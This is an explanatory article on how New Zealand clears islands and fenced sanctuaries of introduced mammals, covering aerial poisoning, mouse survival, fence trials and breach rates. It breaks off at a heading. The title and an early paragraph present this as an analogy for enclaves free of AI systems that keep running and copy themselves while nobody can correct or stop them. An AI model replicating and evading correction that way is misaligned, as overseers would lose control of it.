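# Predator-free islands and fenced sanctuaries in New Zealand, and what they imply for enclaves free of uncontrolled AI

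## Why New Zealand's wildlife needs defended refuges

New Zealand keeps many of its rarest native animals alive on islands and in fenced sanctuaries cleared of the introduced mammals that eat them. Rats, stoats, possums and cats live almost everywhere else. Clearing one of these refuges may take a year, but people must defend it indefinitely because the same kinds of mammals keep breeding across the water or outside the fence.

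If AI systems kept running, and perhaps copied themselves, with nobody able to correct or stop them, people might want to keep some network, facility or community free of them, much as New Zealand keeps some places free of introduced predators. No AI-free enclave of this kind has a history to study, but New Zealand's refuges do. Maria Island became the first rat-free island in 1960, and the Department of Conservation (DOC), the government agency that leads this work on public land, has been clearing others ever since, according to its web page *Eradicating predators from islands*.

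### Animals that evolved without land mammals

New Zealand has been an isolated archipelago for tens of millions of years, and before people came its only land mammals were bats. Birds came to live in ways that mammals do elsewhere. Kiwi probe the forest floor for worms at night, and the kākāpō, a heavy flightless parrot, climbs trees and feeds on plants. The tuatara is a reptile that looks like a lizard but is not one. Wētā are flightless insects related to crickets, and some grow as heavy as a mouse.

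The predators these animals originally faced hunted by sight. The Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026) explains that the animals evolved to freeze and blend in. That works against a hawk, but a stoat can find a motionless bird by scent. Many of the species also live long, grow slowly and cannot fly, so they escape poorly and replace their losses slowly. More than 75% of New Zealand's native reptile, bird, bat and freshwater fish species are now classed as threatened or at risk, and the worst-off could die out within two human generations.

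*Insights paper* (Norbury, Glen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed for DOC the ten small predatory mammals that people brought to New Zealand. The first was the kiore, or Pacific rat, which arrived with Māori settlers around the thirteenth century. European ships later carried in Norway rats, ship rats and house mice. Settlers brought cats and hedgehogs, and in the late nineteenth century they released ferrets, stoats and weasels (together, the mustelids) to control the rabbits they had also introduced. The brushtail possum was brought from Australia to start a fur trade that still exists. Releases continued after colonial times. Ferrets were absent from Northland and Taranaki in the 1960s and settled there only after releases from ferret farms in the 1980s.

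Ngātiwai, an iwi (tribe) of the northern coast, regard one of the ten, the kiore, as a taonga, a treasure that shared their ancestors' voyages, rather than a pest. Under a 2010 agreement with the Minister of Conservation, they look after kiore on two small islands, Mauitaha and Araara, while the species has been eradicated from other islands in the same group.

### What each mammal does

Ship rats are the most common rats on the main islands and a particular danger to small forest birds. They climb very well, raid nests, and kill adult birds up to about their own weight. Norway rats are larger but climb less well, and they do more of their harm near the ground, where they can kill adult seabirds. They can also swim about 2 km, far enough to reach islands close to the coast. Kiore are the smallest of the three, but they probably caused at least 75% of little shearwater nests on Lady Alice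 Island to fail.

Stoats are the main predators of 17 of the 34 forest birds that rank as threatened or at risk, according to a count cited by Norbury and colleagues. Their effect is usually hard to separate from that of ship rats, because the two spread through the country at about the same time. But on Secretary Island in Fiordland, where rodents never established, stoats alone wiped out several bird species, including the mohua and the rock wren. Ferrets seldom climb, so they harm a narrower range of species, but they kill adult kiwi, and the weka, a flightless rail, disappears quickly from places that ferrets reach. Much less is known about weasels, which eat lizards and small birds.

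Possums strip trees of leaves, flowers and fruit, and the damage to the forest may take decades to show. They also eat eggs and birds, and they carry bovine tuberculosis, so farmers have their own reason to want them gone. Cats kill shorebirds, forest birds, kiwi, bats, lizards and tuatara, and spread a parasite that has killed Hector's dolphins. Hedgehogs live mainly on insects, but on riverbeds in the South Island's Mackenzie Basin they accounted for 19% of the recorded killings at monitored bird nests between 1994 and 1999 and 78% in the 2000/01 season. Mice eat insects, lizards and seeds.

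Norbury and colleagues decline to rank the ten by harm. Most field studies measure the effect of controlling several species together, and most published work concerns possums, stoats, ship rats and forest birds. Thin evidence of harm by weasels or hedgehogs may therefore only mean that few people have looked for it.

Introduced predators also keep one another's numbers down, at least in some places. On Te Hauturu-o-Toi / Little Barrier Island, removing cats let kiore increase, and Cook's petrels then raised fewer chicks until managers removed the kiore too. On the main islands, rats can increase after possum, mustelid or cat control, and mice after rat control, though food supply also matters. This is a strong argument for removing all the predators from a site at once. So far, people have managed that only where they can close the boundary.

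### Why low numbers are not enough

The damage was surprisingly hard to see. In the 1970s, ecologists suspected the mammals but were far from certain, according to *New Zealand ecosanctuaries* (Innes, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2019). *Ecosanctuaries in the spotlight*, a summary of that article by the conservation trust Predator Free NZ, quotes the explanation at length. Some birds, such as the tīeke, or saddleback, plainly could not live with the mammals, while others, including kiwi, seemed to tolerate them. But the adults of these seemingly tolerant species were long-lived. Predators were taking their young, and small, ageing populations persisted for decades as they declined. The cause gradually became clear after mammals were eradicated from islands in the 1980s and threatened birds were moved there.

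Managers can suppress pests, keeping their numbers low by repeated trapping and poisoning, or eradicate them from an area. The Department of Conservation says suppression is enough for some birds, including kiwi, the fantail and the tūī, a native honeyeater. But the tīeke, the hihi (stitchbird), the kākāpō and many seabirds depend on places where several predator species are absent.

A few predators can wipe out a local bird population. According to Norbury and colleagues, a single litter of stoats was enough to eliminate South Island saddleback at each of two sites, Maud Island and the Orokonui sanctuary near Dunedin.

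### The kinds of refuge

The kinds of refuge differ in their boundaries. Offshore islands are too far out for pests to swim to, so pests arrive with people, boats and cargo. Nearshore islands lie within about 2 km of the main islands, and some pests can reach them unaided. The 2 km limit suits Norway rats but is only approximate for stoats, which can swim about 5 km. DOC counts every island more than 500 m out as offshore, so an island in its offshore count may be well within swimming range.

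A ring-fenced site is a piece of the mainland completely enclosed by a pest fence. The fence is useful only if managers first eradicate the pests inside it and can then find and remove those that get in later, as Innes and colleagues point out. A fenced peninsula has a fence across its neck and the sea on its other sides. A short fence can therefore protect a lot of land, but animals can walk or swim around the ends. Tāwharanui, north of Auckland, protects 588 ha with 2.5 km of fence, and Predator Free NZ's *Fenced sanctuaries* describes the fence as "leaky" because it does not meet the sea. Cape Kidnappers in Hawke's Bay has 9.6 km of fence around some 2,600 ha, and *Working with communities and sanctuaries*, from the state research institute Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research, mentions that staff there must constantly remove small numbers of predators.

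Unfenced sites with continuous pest control are the most common kind of sanctuary, though strictly they are not refuges, because some pests always remain. Control can still keep pest numbers low. At Pirongia in the Waikato, managers track ship rats with tunnels that hold inked cards, and record the share of tunnels in which rats leave footprints. That share was 61.8% before control and averaged 1.3% after control between 2007 and 2013. If the work stopped, rats would move back in from the surrounding land.

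### How much land the refuges cover

The Department of Conservation gives the number of predator-free islands as "110+", and Tudor Rose's *Celebrating 25 Years of Action for Biodiversity* gives 117, though neither count is dated. The best guide to their total area is the Department's *Review of progress against the PF 2025 goals*, with figures to June 2025. In it, the Department expects that clearing Auckland Island (46,000 ha) will more than double the area of pest-free islands, so the present total must be less than 46,000 ha. Innes and colleagues put the pest-free share of all offshore island area at 10%, up from 0.5% before the eradications.

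Fenced land is much scarcer. In late 2018, Innes and colleagues counted 84 "ecosanctuaries", defined as community-backed projects of more than 25 ha that control several pest mammals. Seven were ring-fenced sites, seven were fenced peninsulas, 19 were islands and 51 were unfenced. Together they covered 61,749 ha, or 0.2% of New Zealand. The count understates the number of refuges because it leaves out small fenced plots and the remote islands that DOC manages without much community involvement.

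Maungatautari covers about 3,400 ha, more than all the other ring-fenced sites put together, according to Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Creating pest free sanctuaries for New Zealand*. By that account, ring-fenced sites total less than 6,800 ha.

### Zealandia and Maungatautari

Zealandia is a 225 ha sanctuary in a Wellington valley that once supplied the city's water. Trials that began in 1994 tested different fence designs on pest animals, and in 1999 builders finished an 8.6 km fence meant to keep out animals from deer to mice. Staff removed the mammals inside it within a year, although mice later got back in. It was the first pest-fenced sanctuary on that scale, and its managers let others copy the fence design for free.

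Maungatautari is an old volcano surrounded by Waikato farmland. A community trust tested the method in two small enclosures, then closed a 47 km fence around the forested mountain in 2006 and began poisoning pests. By 2007 mice were the only pest mammals left inside. Iwi and the wider community manage the sanctuary together. Much of what people know about running a long fence comes from Maungatautari.

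Predator Free 2050, a programme the government announced in 2016, aims to eradicate rats, possums, mustelids and, since March 2026, feral cats from all of New Zealand by 2050. DOC, which leads the programme, is focusing mainly on developing better tools and methods until 2030, because nobody can yet eradicate these predators from the main islands at an affordable cost.

### The working parts, and some terms

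Until that changes, a refuge needs several measures working together. People first eradicate every pest species they can, and build a fence where the sea does not act as a barrier. They slow the arrival of new pests through quarantine, which means inspecting and cleaning people, boats and goods before they reach the refuge. For pests that arrive anyway, they maintain surveillance with a standing network of traps, tracking tunnels, cameras and dogs, and hunt down what they find. All of this needs funding every year.

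Several terms here are easy to confuse. A breach is a gap in a fence, such as a tear made by a falling tree, whether or not any animal uses it. An incursion is the arrival of a pest such as a rat inside the refuge, whether through a breach or by boat. Rats have established once they breed inside and form a population. Reinvasion is the return of a species that managers had already eradicated, but some writers mean the arrival of one animal and others mean a breeding population. A site with ten recorded arrivals and no young may have been reinvaded ten times by the first definition and never by the second. DOC uses "elimination" for land where the resident pests are gone and newcomers still appear but do not breed.

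## Removing every pest from an island or a fenced site

Every refuge begins with an eradication, which means killing every pest rather than just keeping numbers low. A trapper who only wants fewer rats can stop when the next one costs too much to catch, but a team clearing an island has to kill the last rat, even if it avoids traps or lives on a cliff. DOC's manual for poisoning rats from helicopters, *Rat eradication using aerial baiting* (Broome, Golding and colleagues, 2017), counts even a very large kill as a failure if it falls short of eradication.

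### What eradication requires

An eradication works only if the method reaches every animal, the animals die faster than they breed, and no others arrive to replace them.

An attempt to eradicate rats from Henderson Island, in the Pitcairn group in the South Pacific, narrowly failed. In August 2011 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait on the 43 km² island. Staff stayed for three months and saw no rats. A visitor saw one in March 2012, and the population later recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* (Amos, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) estimated from DNA that about 60 to 80 rats had survived. If the original population was as large as the recovered one, the poison killed about 99.9% of the rats.

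Amos and colleagues assumed in their simulations that rat numbers triple in each generation. At that rate, 70 survivors become more than 50,000 rats in six generations. The population would still grow if half the rats were killed in every generation, and would shrink only if more than two-thirds were. Managers therefore try to kill all the rats within a few weeks, outside the breeding season.

The sea usually keeps pests from returning to a cleared island, but not always. A single poisoning operation removed three species of rat from Pearl Island, but far more rats swam back than expected, according to Russell and Broome (2016), in *Fifty years of rodent eradications in New Zealand*.

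### Poisoning an island from the air

Early poisons acted quickly, so a rat that ate a little and felt ill would not touch the bait again. In the late 1970s chemists developed anticoagulants that kill a rat several days after it eats a lethal dose, so it does not learn to avoid the bait in time. One of these, brodifacoum, is now the standard poison for clearing islands.

Before an operation, the team checks the size of the island, because published areas are sometimes wrong and the operation fails if the bait runs out. It lists every place where a rat could live, including rock stacks, caves and the spaces under buildings. Where rats have plenty of natural food all year, the team first puts out non-toxic bait to find out whether all of them will eat it. Deer and rabbits can eat so much bait that some rats get none, so the team may reduce deer and rabbit numbers beforehand or spread extra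 bait. The team also sets up quarantine and takes DNA samples from the rats, in case it later needs to find out where a rat came from.

In New Zealand, managers prefer to spread bait between winter and early spring. Food is scarce then, and rats are at their fewest and not breeding, so there is more bait for each rat, according to Scoop's *Campbell Island Rat Eradication Information Sheet*. Winter may not be essential, at least for mice, because managers have learned on the subantarctic islands that they can eradicate mice in summer, according to the University of Auckland's *Making New Zealand’s subantarctic islands pest free* (2022).

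A spinning disc on a bucket slung beneath the helicopter throws cereal pellets up to 50 m to each side. Satellite navigation guides the pilot along parallel lines, spaced so that each strip overlaps half of the one before. The bucket spreads 4 kg per hectare, and the overlap doubles this to 8 kg on the ground. The pilot makes extra passes along the coast, where rats often feed, and over slopes steeper than 50 degrees, which have more surface area than a flat map shows.

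About ten days later, the team spreads another 4.5 kg per hectare. Young rats that were still in the nest during the first drop can eat this fresh bait, which also replaces any that rain has spoiled. Pilots fly the second set of lines on a different heading so that gaps in the two drops are unlikely to coincide. Bad weather often delays the second drop, and the average interval across 27 past projects was 21 days.

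Bait has to fall in every rat's home range because a rat may not travel far enough to find any before the bait rots or other animals eat it. The pellets weigh about 2 g, so 8 kg per hectare is about 4,000 pellets, or two for every five square metres. At that density, the main danger is a patch with no bait. A bucket may jam for a few seconds, or a pilot may resume too far along a line after refilling, and the navigation record will still show that the helicopter flew over the spot. Broome and colleagues therefore ask for overlapping strips and two drops. They also advise against spreading bait more thinly, because that makes the bucket more likely to jam.

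The team waits for a forecast of three nights without significant rain and tries to cover the island in one day. If it took longer, rats could move from untreated ground to places where the bait was already gone. Staff examine the flight lines on a computer the same day and fill any gaps. Managers generally wait two years before they check the result, so that any survivors can breed to numbers that are easier to detect (Broome 2009, in *Beyond Kapiti*).

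### What the poison does to native birds

Birds can die from eating the pellets or from eating poisoned animals. Birds that feed on nectar are at little risk, but weka eat almost anything, including carcasses, so they are at risk from both. Before managers poisoned the rats on Kapiti Island in 1996, they moved 243 weka and 66 robins elsewhere (Chilvers and McClelland, 2023, *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation*).

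Some of the birds that stayed on Kapiti died. Researchers used radio-tagged birds to estimate losses of up to 5% of kiwi and 20% of kākā, a forest parrot, though some of the missing kākā may have flown away. *From small Maria to massive Campbell* (Towns and Broome, 2003) reports that robins then nested more successfully than before, and that by 1998 the number of saddleback pairs had risen by 120%, although ecologists had expected the species to die out on the island. Weka returned to their former numbers within three years.

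Poisoning can therefore leave a bird population better off if it eradicates the rats, because the birds suffer one loss instead of losing eggs and chicks every year. If the eradication fails, the bird deaths bring little benefit. On Kapiti, local residents, an outdoors club and an environmental group opposed the plan because brodifacoum persists and bait dropped from the air is indiscriminate. On Red Mercury Island, researchers found residues in the livers of blackbirds eight months after the poisoning.

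Poison that passes up the food chain can also help managers. On Tuhua / Mayor Island in 2000, all four cats with working radio collars died within ten days of a bait drop aimed at rats, and later searches found no cats.

### From Maria Island to Campbell Island

New Zealanders eradicated rats from islands before they knew it was possible. In 1959 people found hundreds of dead white-faced storm petrels on Maria Island, which covers 1 ha, and blamed Norway rats. They scattered some poison over the next few years, and the rats disappeared. Russell and Broome date the eradication to 1959 and its confirmation to 1964, while DOC gives 1960. Between 1970 and 1975, staff poisoned rats around the seabird colonies on Titi Island to reduce rat numbers, and found six years later that none were left.

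Experts at a national meeting in 1976 still thought it unlikely that an island could be cleared of pests. Researchers then tested methods on small islands. On Breaksea Island in Fiordland, they cut tracks through 170 ha and put out 743 bait stations about 50 m apart. They finished in 1988 after 21 days of baiting. This method took too much labour for most large islands, so teams turned to helicopters, at first with buckets made for fighting fires. These dropped most of the bait along the flight path, and people had to fill the gaps by hand. Buckets designed to spread bait, along with satellite navigation, made it practical to clear larger islands in the 1990s.

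The areas and dates below are those given by Towns and Broome.

| Island | Area (ha) | Year | Rats removed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1 | 1960 | Norway rat | Poison scattered by hand |
| Hawea | 9 | 1986 | Norway rat | Bait stations |
| Breaksea | 170 | 1988 | Norway rat | Bait stations |
| Red Mercury | 225 | 1992 | Kiore | Helicopter with fire-fighting bucket |
| Kapiti | 1,965 | 1996 | Norway rat and kiore | Helicopter, two drops |
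| Campbell | 11,300 | 2001 | Norway rat | Helicopter |

Norway rats settled on Campbell Island, a rugged subantarctic nature reserve, soon after people discovered it in 1810, according to Pete McClelland, who led the eradication. The island's cats had already died out, possibly because plants grew back over the open ground after staff removed the sheep. In the winter of 2001, helicopters baited the whole island, including the sea cliffs. It was officially declared rat-free in May 2003, according to the Department of Conservation's *Celebrating 20 years of Aotearoa New Zealand’s largest island eradication of predators* (2024). The team had hoped to catch snipe, rear them in captivity and bring them back in 10 to 20 years, but within two years the birds had returned on their own from a tiny rock stack nearby.

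The eradication of rats from Campbell Island was the largest in the world at the time and is still New Zealand's largest island clearance. Teams have since cleared larger islands elsewhere, including Australia's Macquarie Island. In New Zealand, managers turned to combinations of pests that were harder to remove. On the joined islands of Rangitoto and Motutapu, they removed eleven mammal species in two campaigns fifteen years apart.

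The largest project now planned is on Auckland Island, which covers 46,119 ha, about four times the area of Campbell Island. It is still in preparation. Researchers had studied the island by 2022 to inform the planning, and DOC's progress figures to June 2025 still treated its clearance as a future gain. Mice on the main island may number fewer than one per hectare, but a team would still have to put bait in every possible habitat. DOC's standard for mice is at least 8 kg of bait per hectare in each of two drops, or about 740 tonnes for the whole island. Russell and Broome expect costs and logistics to make current methods unworkable on islands larger than perhaps 20,000 ha. They suggest borrowing from possum control, which has cut its bait rates by 90% since 1990, though a small mistake matters much more in an eradication.

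### How often eradication succeeds

Russell and Broome count 117 islands that New Zealanders have cleared of introduced mammals in 50 years, including roughly a third of all islands over 5 ha. This counts only successes, so it does not give a success rate. Worldwide, 578 of 719 operations to eradicate rodents (80%) had succeeded by 2015, according to the database that Amos and colleagues used. That figure combines early experiments with modern operations, and temperate islands with tropical ones, where several recent attempts have failed.

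New Zealand accounts for nearly a quarter of the world's island pest eradications, but the pace has slowed, according to the Science Media Centre's *NZ tops world for island pest eradication*. One likely reason is that the Department of Conservation has already cleared most of the islands it controls, which are mainly small and uninhabited. Clearing Stewart Island and Great Barrier Island would raise the pest-free share of offshore island area from 10% to 50%, but people live on both and would have to agree.

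### Clearing Maungatautari

A fenced forest on the mainland usually holds more kinds of pest than an island does. Teams at fenced sites have tried to remove up to fifteen mammal species, including deer, pigs, possums, rabbits, rats and their predators. They removed every species at some sites, but one or more remained at others, according to *Pest eradication technology* (Speedy, Day and Innes, 2007), which uses the 3,400 ha Maungatautari reserve as its case study.

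Clearance can't last until the fence is closed, because animals from the surrounding farmland can replace those that die. The large animals also compete with the rats for bait. The team at Maungatautari therefore had to do more than poison the forest, and Speedy and colleagues discuss finding and removing survivors as a separate problem. Managers cleared most of the pest species from an area almost twice the size of Kapiti Island, but mice were among the survivors.

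### Why mice survive

Landcare Research's *Lessons from ecosanctuaries* reports that mice survive pest removal at nearly all pest-fenced sanctuaries. They then become abundant because the rats, stoats, weasels and cats that killed them or competed with them are gone.

A mouse needs much less space than a rat. Researchers on Saddle Island measured mouse home ranges of 0.15 to 0.48 ha. Bait stations placed 50 m apart provide one station per 0.25 ha, so the smallest ranges may contain none. On Mokoia Island in 1989, managers spaced their stations for Norway rats and found mice after the rats had gone.

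Mice also eat little at a time and often only sample a new food. Some can tolerate far more brodifacoum than others. On Maud Island in 2014, one mouse was still alive about 60 days after the first bait drop. Where rats are present, mice avoid them, so managers may not know that mice are there.

DOC therefore asks for more bait in the second drop against mice than against rats, and at least 14 days between drops. It also advises managers to assume that mice are present if they probably are. The team on Great Mercury Island baited to the mouse standard although it had found no mice. These precautions seem to work on islands. By about 2017, 28 of 36 attempts to clear mice from New Zealand islands of more than 1 ha had succeeded, and most of the failures came before managers adopted the current method. *A trial on Te Pākeka/Maud Island for reducing aerial baiting sow-rates* tested whether less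 bait would be enough.

Many managers of fenced sites tolerate mice and at most trap or poison them to keep numbers down. A site with mice can still protect birds well. Researchers filmed six forest bird nests at Maungatautari for more than 400 hours and recorded only one visit by a mouse. On Waikawa Island the shore plover, a rare wading bird, breeds very successfully alongside many mice.

Insects and lizards do less well where mice remain. Between 2011 and 2016, researchers at Maungatautari eradicated mice from one fenced enclosure and let them increase in another. Where mice were plentiful, beetles, spiders, earthworms and wētā were fewer and smaller, but mice had no measurable effect on tree seedlings. On Mana Island, McGregor's skink increased after managers eradicated mice in 1989. Mice also make it harder to notice a new rat, because they cover tracking cards in footprints and take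 bait from traps.

### Survivors or new arrivals

When a rat turns up after an eradication, managers need to know whether it survived the poison or came from elsewhere. If it survived, they may need to bait more thoroughly, but if it arrived later, more bait will clear the island only until the next rat lands. For years, managers of the Noises, a group of islands near Auckland, mistook repeated reinvasion by Norway rats for failed eradications.

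DNA can often show whether a rat caught after an eradication comes from the old island population or arrived from elsewhere. Geneticists look at short repeated stretches of DNA whose length varies from animal to animal. Each length at a given place in the genome is called an allele. Rat populations that have bred separately for some time have different mixtures of alleles, so researchers can compare the new rat's DNA with samples from the old population and from places nearby.

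*Insular pest control within a metapopulation context* (Russell, Mackay and Abdelkrim, 2009) describes ship rats on Goat Island, which covers 9.3 ha and lies 50 m from the mainland at low tide. DOC cleared the island of rats in 1994, but they were back by 1996. In 2005 the researchers trapped all 30 rats they could find. These rats had an average of 3.2 alleles at each genetic locus tested, against 6.0 and 5.7 at two mainland sites, as expected if a few animals had founded the population. One scarred, pregnant female resembled the mainland rats and had probably just swum across. Rats were on the island again by May 2007.

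On Henderson, by contrast, the DNA evidence suggested that some rats had survived the poisoning. The rats caught afterwards matched the old Henderson population and not the rats of Pitcairn, the nearest island with rats, 200 km away. Amos and colleagues estimated the number of survivors from how much the allele frequencies had changed. When only *N* animals survive to breed, chance typically shifts the frequency *p* of an allele by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/2*N*). For an allele that starts at 50%, that is about 16 percentage points with five survivors but only 5 with fifty. The observed changes fitted a breeding population of about 50, give or take 30, or some 60 to 80 rats in all. Resistance to the poison did not explain their survival, because every captured rat that was fed at least 0.2 mg of brodifacoum per kilogram of body weight died.

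The method depends on the two populations being genetically different. Goat Island's rats differed clearly from those across the channel, but rats at the two mainland sites, a similar distance apart, had mixed so much that they were hard to tell apart. Mice on either side of a new fence were a single population until it closed, so for some years afterwards DNA may not show whether a mouse caught inside is descended from survivors or has just come through the fence.

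## How a pest fence works and how it is breached

A pest fence has to stop every pest that lives outside it, along its whole length and all year round. In the 1990s some New Zealand and Australian specialists thought no fence could do this. *Multiple-Species Exclusion Fencing and Technology for Mainland Sites* (Day and MacGibbon, 2007) describes ten years of trials meant to prove them wrong.

The work began in 1996, when a landowner wanted to keep browsing animals out of native plantings. Both authors worked for Xcluder, the company that later sold the fences, and Day also co-wrote the main study of breaches. So much of the evidence about these fences comes from people with an interest in their success, although sanctuary staff collected the field records.

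### Trials on wild animals

Day and MacGibbon tested fences by building them into eight-sided pens about 12 m across. The outer side of the fence faced inwards, so an animal trying to escape met the same side as an animal trying to enter a sanctuary. They caught wild animals, put them in one at a time and filmed them from a tower. Some animals had up to three weeks alone with food and shelter, while others had a person in the pen with them, which made them try as hard as they could to escape.

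An early design, a 1.2 m wire mesh fence with electrified wires on two sets of brackets, held every Norway rat, ferret, hedgehog, rabbit and hare, which seldom tried to climb it. But 12 of 13 cats got over, as did 12 of 25 possums, three of five ship rats and three of four stoats. The stoats ran past the wires in the second or so between pulses, and one possum took 42 shocks before it crossed. A shock stops an animal only if it chooses to turn back, so Day and MacGibbon gave up on electricity and based their designs on the animals' physical abilities.

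The mesh must be fine enough to stop mice. In tests, mice had up to 24 hours to get through a mesh partition to food, water and shelter. All the young mice and 71% of the adults got through square holes 10 mm wide. No adult got through 8 mm holes, but one of the 24 young mice did, and the narrowest gap any mouse got through was 7.1 mm. Day and MacGibbon therefore allow no gap wider than 6 mm anywhere on the fence, including at gates and joins. They use stainless steel mesh with holes of 6 by 25 mm, welded so that the holes stay the same size. Zealandia's fence had woven mesh. Some of its holes did not stay under 6 mm, and mice got back in.

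To stop animals digging under the fence, builders lay a skirt of the same mesh flat on the ground outside it, extending at least 300 mm, and cover it with about 50 mm of earth. This works better than burying mesh upright, because rabbits can fairly easily dig under mesh buried a metre deep. In the trials, animals dug at the foot of the fence, hit the skirt, moved out by up to 200 mm and then started again somewhere else along the fence. None began digging more than 250 mm out, and none found the edge of the skirt, even after three weeks. Rats did get under the skirt when a log lay along its edge, because the log gave them something solid to dig against. Staff therefore need to keep the ground along the fence clear.

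The top of the fence has to stop climbers and jumpers. In the design that now surrounds Maungatautari, the mesh is 2 m high and a smooth steel hood sticks out 330 mm on the pests' side. An animal can climb the mesh easily, but at the top it has to reach outwards and pull itself over metal it cannot grip. Cats had the longest reach of any New Zealand pest and could jump 1.8 m straight up, but none got over. In Mauritius, where the fence also had to stop macaques, Day and MacGibbon needed a longer hood.

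Much of a pest fence's height is there to stop cats. Another design has a band of smooth steel that stops mice, rats, stoats and possums at 1.3 m. Above the band is loose plastic netting, which sags when cats climb it and makes them let go. In earlier work, stoats jumped across a flat steel band 600 mm wide, so the designers added a rolled cap. Agnew (2018), who tested predator barriers for the company Zero Invasive Predators, reports that where cats do not matter, a fence 1.1 m high or lower holds almost all possums, rats and stoats.

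Corners are weak points. Animals ran along the foot of the fence until it changed direction, and made more than three-quarters of their escape attempts there. In a tight corner, stoats, possums and cats could jump off one side and land on top of the other. Many animals also learned by trial and error, repeating one method until it had clearly failed and then trying another. Macaques that had learned to cross a poor fence helped others across. A short test can therefore make a fence look better than it is, because it gives animals less time to learn.

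No animal of the 16 species got past the final designs, although in some cases Day and MacGibbon had to adapt the fence to the species or the ground. They tested large numbers of mice, ship rats, possums and cats, including 87 ship rats on the hooded fence alone, but only six stoats across two designs. If one stoat in five could cross, all six would still fail about a quarter of the time. The animals were also trying to leave a bare pen, which may differ from trying to enter a forest full of food. Day and MacGibbon therefore give more weight to results from real sites.

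### Gates, streams and alarms

A pest fence needs openings for people and streams. Xcluder's sites have pedestrian and vehicle gates with two doors, which work like an airlock if people close one door before opening the other, and separate gates for streams. Day and MacGibbon found that none of these openings weakened a fence unless somebody left one open by accident. Alarms on the gates can alert staff, and at Maungatautari a remote surveillance system also reports fallen trees.

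A public road or railway cannot easily have a double gate. Agnew tested whether bright light would keep rats from crossing the gap it leaves in a fence. His team released ten ship rats, one at a time, near a 20 m gap between two fences, and lit the gap for half of them. All ten went through. In a second trial, the team lit most of the gap but left a dark strip along one side. Eighteen of 20 rats entered the gap, and all 18 eventually crossed. Light slowed them down. Only one of the eight that met the lit side crossed at once, compared with seven of the ten that met the dark side. Seventeen of the 18 ran through trap boxes that the team had made safe and placed along the fences. An open road with lights and traps might therefore catch most rats, but it would be a much weaker barrier than a closed fence.

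### What opens a fence

Day and MacGibbon followed 18 fenced sites, nearly all in New Zealand, for between six months and eight years. Pests got into nine of them. They got past eight of the ten fences longer than 1 km but only one of the eight shorter ones.

At two of the nine sites, Tāwharanui and Horseshoe Bay, the fence had open ends at the sea. At three, somebody had left a gate open, although erosion may also have contributed at two of these. Falling trees let animals into two more, and erosion under the fence let mice into another. At Riccarton Bush in Christchurch, a human mistake let a cat in. Day and MacGibbon mention people leaving a vehicle or platform so close to a fence that an animal could jump from it.

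They report that no pest appeared inside any site without a known fault in the fence. This is good evidence that the design works, but it's weaker than it sounds, because staff who find a rat then look for a cause, and on a long fence they may well find one. For Macraes Flat in Otago, the recorded cause is an open gate and "possible erosion".

Maungatautari has the most detailed log of fence faults. Over three years, staff recorded at least 12 serious ones, of which ten were caused by falling trees, one by a vehicle gate left open and one by a stream gate that jammed open. This averages about four a year, but the main fence was finished only in 2006, near the end of the period, so the yearly number for the finished fence is probably higher.

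People can also damage a fence on purpose. About 20 years after Zealandia's fence went up, somebody used a power tool to cut a hole in it big enough for predators, according to New Zealand Geographic's *Hole deliberately cut in Zealandia ecosanctuary predator fence*. It was the first attack of its kind on the fence. A member of the public found the hole on a Sunday morning. Staff had checked the fence the day before, so the sanctuary's director, Danielle Shanahan, thought that at best the hole had been open for a few hours overnight. The breeding season, when the birds are particularly vulnerable, was just beginning. Staff set traps and lures in case something had got in, and the sanctuary considered adding security cameras.

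A person with a power tool can cut through mesh of any size. A sanctuary can only find the hole quickly, so it needs to know how long a gap can stay open before an animal comes through.

### How soon an animal finds a gap

Connolly (2008), in *The Potential for Re-Invasion by Mammalian Pests at Maungatautari Ecological Island*, filmed simulated breaches at the Maungatautari fence. Some imitated damage from a falling tree, and others imitated the hole a flood scours under a fence. He placed them beside both forest and pasture, and ran the study once in summer and once in winter.

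The cameras recorded 788 pest sightings in summer and 428 in winter, with the biggest seasonal difference in rodents. Rodents, possums and cats were common in both seasons. Neither the type of breach nor the land next to it significantly affected the number of sightings, except that rabbits were more common beside pasture. More than 95% of sightings, excluding rabbits and hares, were at night.

Within 24 hours, pests had found 95% of the breaches in summer and 92.5% in winter. Animals did not always enter the breaches they found, but they did so more often in summer. Rodents were the most likely to enter, and about 87% of the mice seen on camera entered a breach at ground level. The number of species that had entered kept growing over seven days, and every species proved willing to enter. Stoats and their relatives rarely appeared but almost always entered when they did, so Connolly thought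 the low number of sightings might understate the threat from them.

Connolly, Day and King published this work in *Estimating the potential for reinvasion by mammalian pests through pest-exclusion fencing* (2009), with a model that predicts the chance of a pest getting in when repairs are late. One of its estimates is widely quoted. The NZ Herald reported a 99% likelihood of reinvasion within 24 hours of a breach, usually by mice or ship rats, and credited the figure to a study led by Bruce Burns, an ecologist at the University of Auckland. Agnew traces the estimate to the research at Maungatautari and gives it as 99% in summer and 85% in winter. The 99% therefore applies only to summer, and it is an estimate for simulated breaches at one sanctuary.

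It is also hard to reconcile with the thesis, because pests cannot have entered 99% of the summer breaches within a day if they found only 95% of them in that time. The figures may differ because the 95% is a count from cameras and the 99% is an estimate from a model. Either way, a gap left open for a full day will almost certainly let something in.

### Rats in the hood

The films also showed ship rats using the gutter formed by the curled edge of the steel hood as a path, an unintended effect of the fence design. Connolly and colleagues found that rats travelled and foraged there far more than on the ground below. A camera pointed at the foot of the fence would miss most of them, so the breach experiments probably underestimated the risk from ship rats.

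In the summer of 2015–16, researchers returned to Maungatautari and put cameras in the gutter and tracking cards both in the gutter and at the foot of the fence. Over 131 camera-nights they recorded 42 visits by ship rats and four by mice. Rats marked 35% of the cards in the gutter and none of those on the ground, while mice marked 28% of the cards on the ground. The earlier study had recorded 187 rats in 28 summer nights, so numbers evidently vary a lot from year to year or place to place.

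The gutter suits rats because it gives them cover from the cats that patrol the fence and because wētā, which rats can eat, gather there. The researchers put lamps in some sections, but the light did not keep rats away, and it had not in Agnew's trials either. The surroundings made more difference, as cameras recorded 29 rat visits beside forest and 13 beside pasture, even though they spent more nights beside pasture. This disagrees with the earlier finding that adjacent land made no difference. If the later result is right, a strip of open ground outside a fence would help keep rats away, and a new fence would be better built through pasture.

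A rat in the gutter is still outside the sanctuary, but because it runs along the top of the fence night after night, it is likely to be one of the first animals to find a gap there.

### The risk hour by hour

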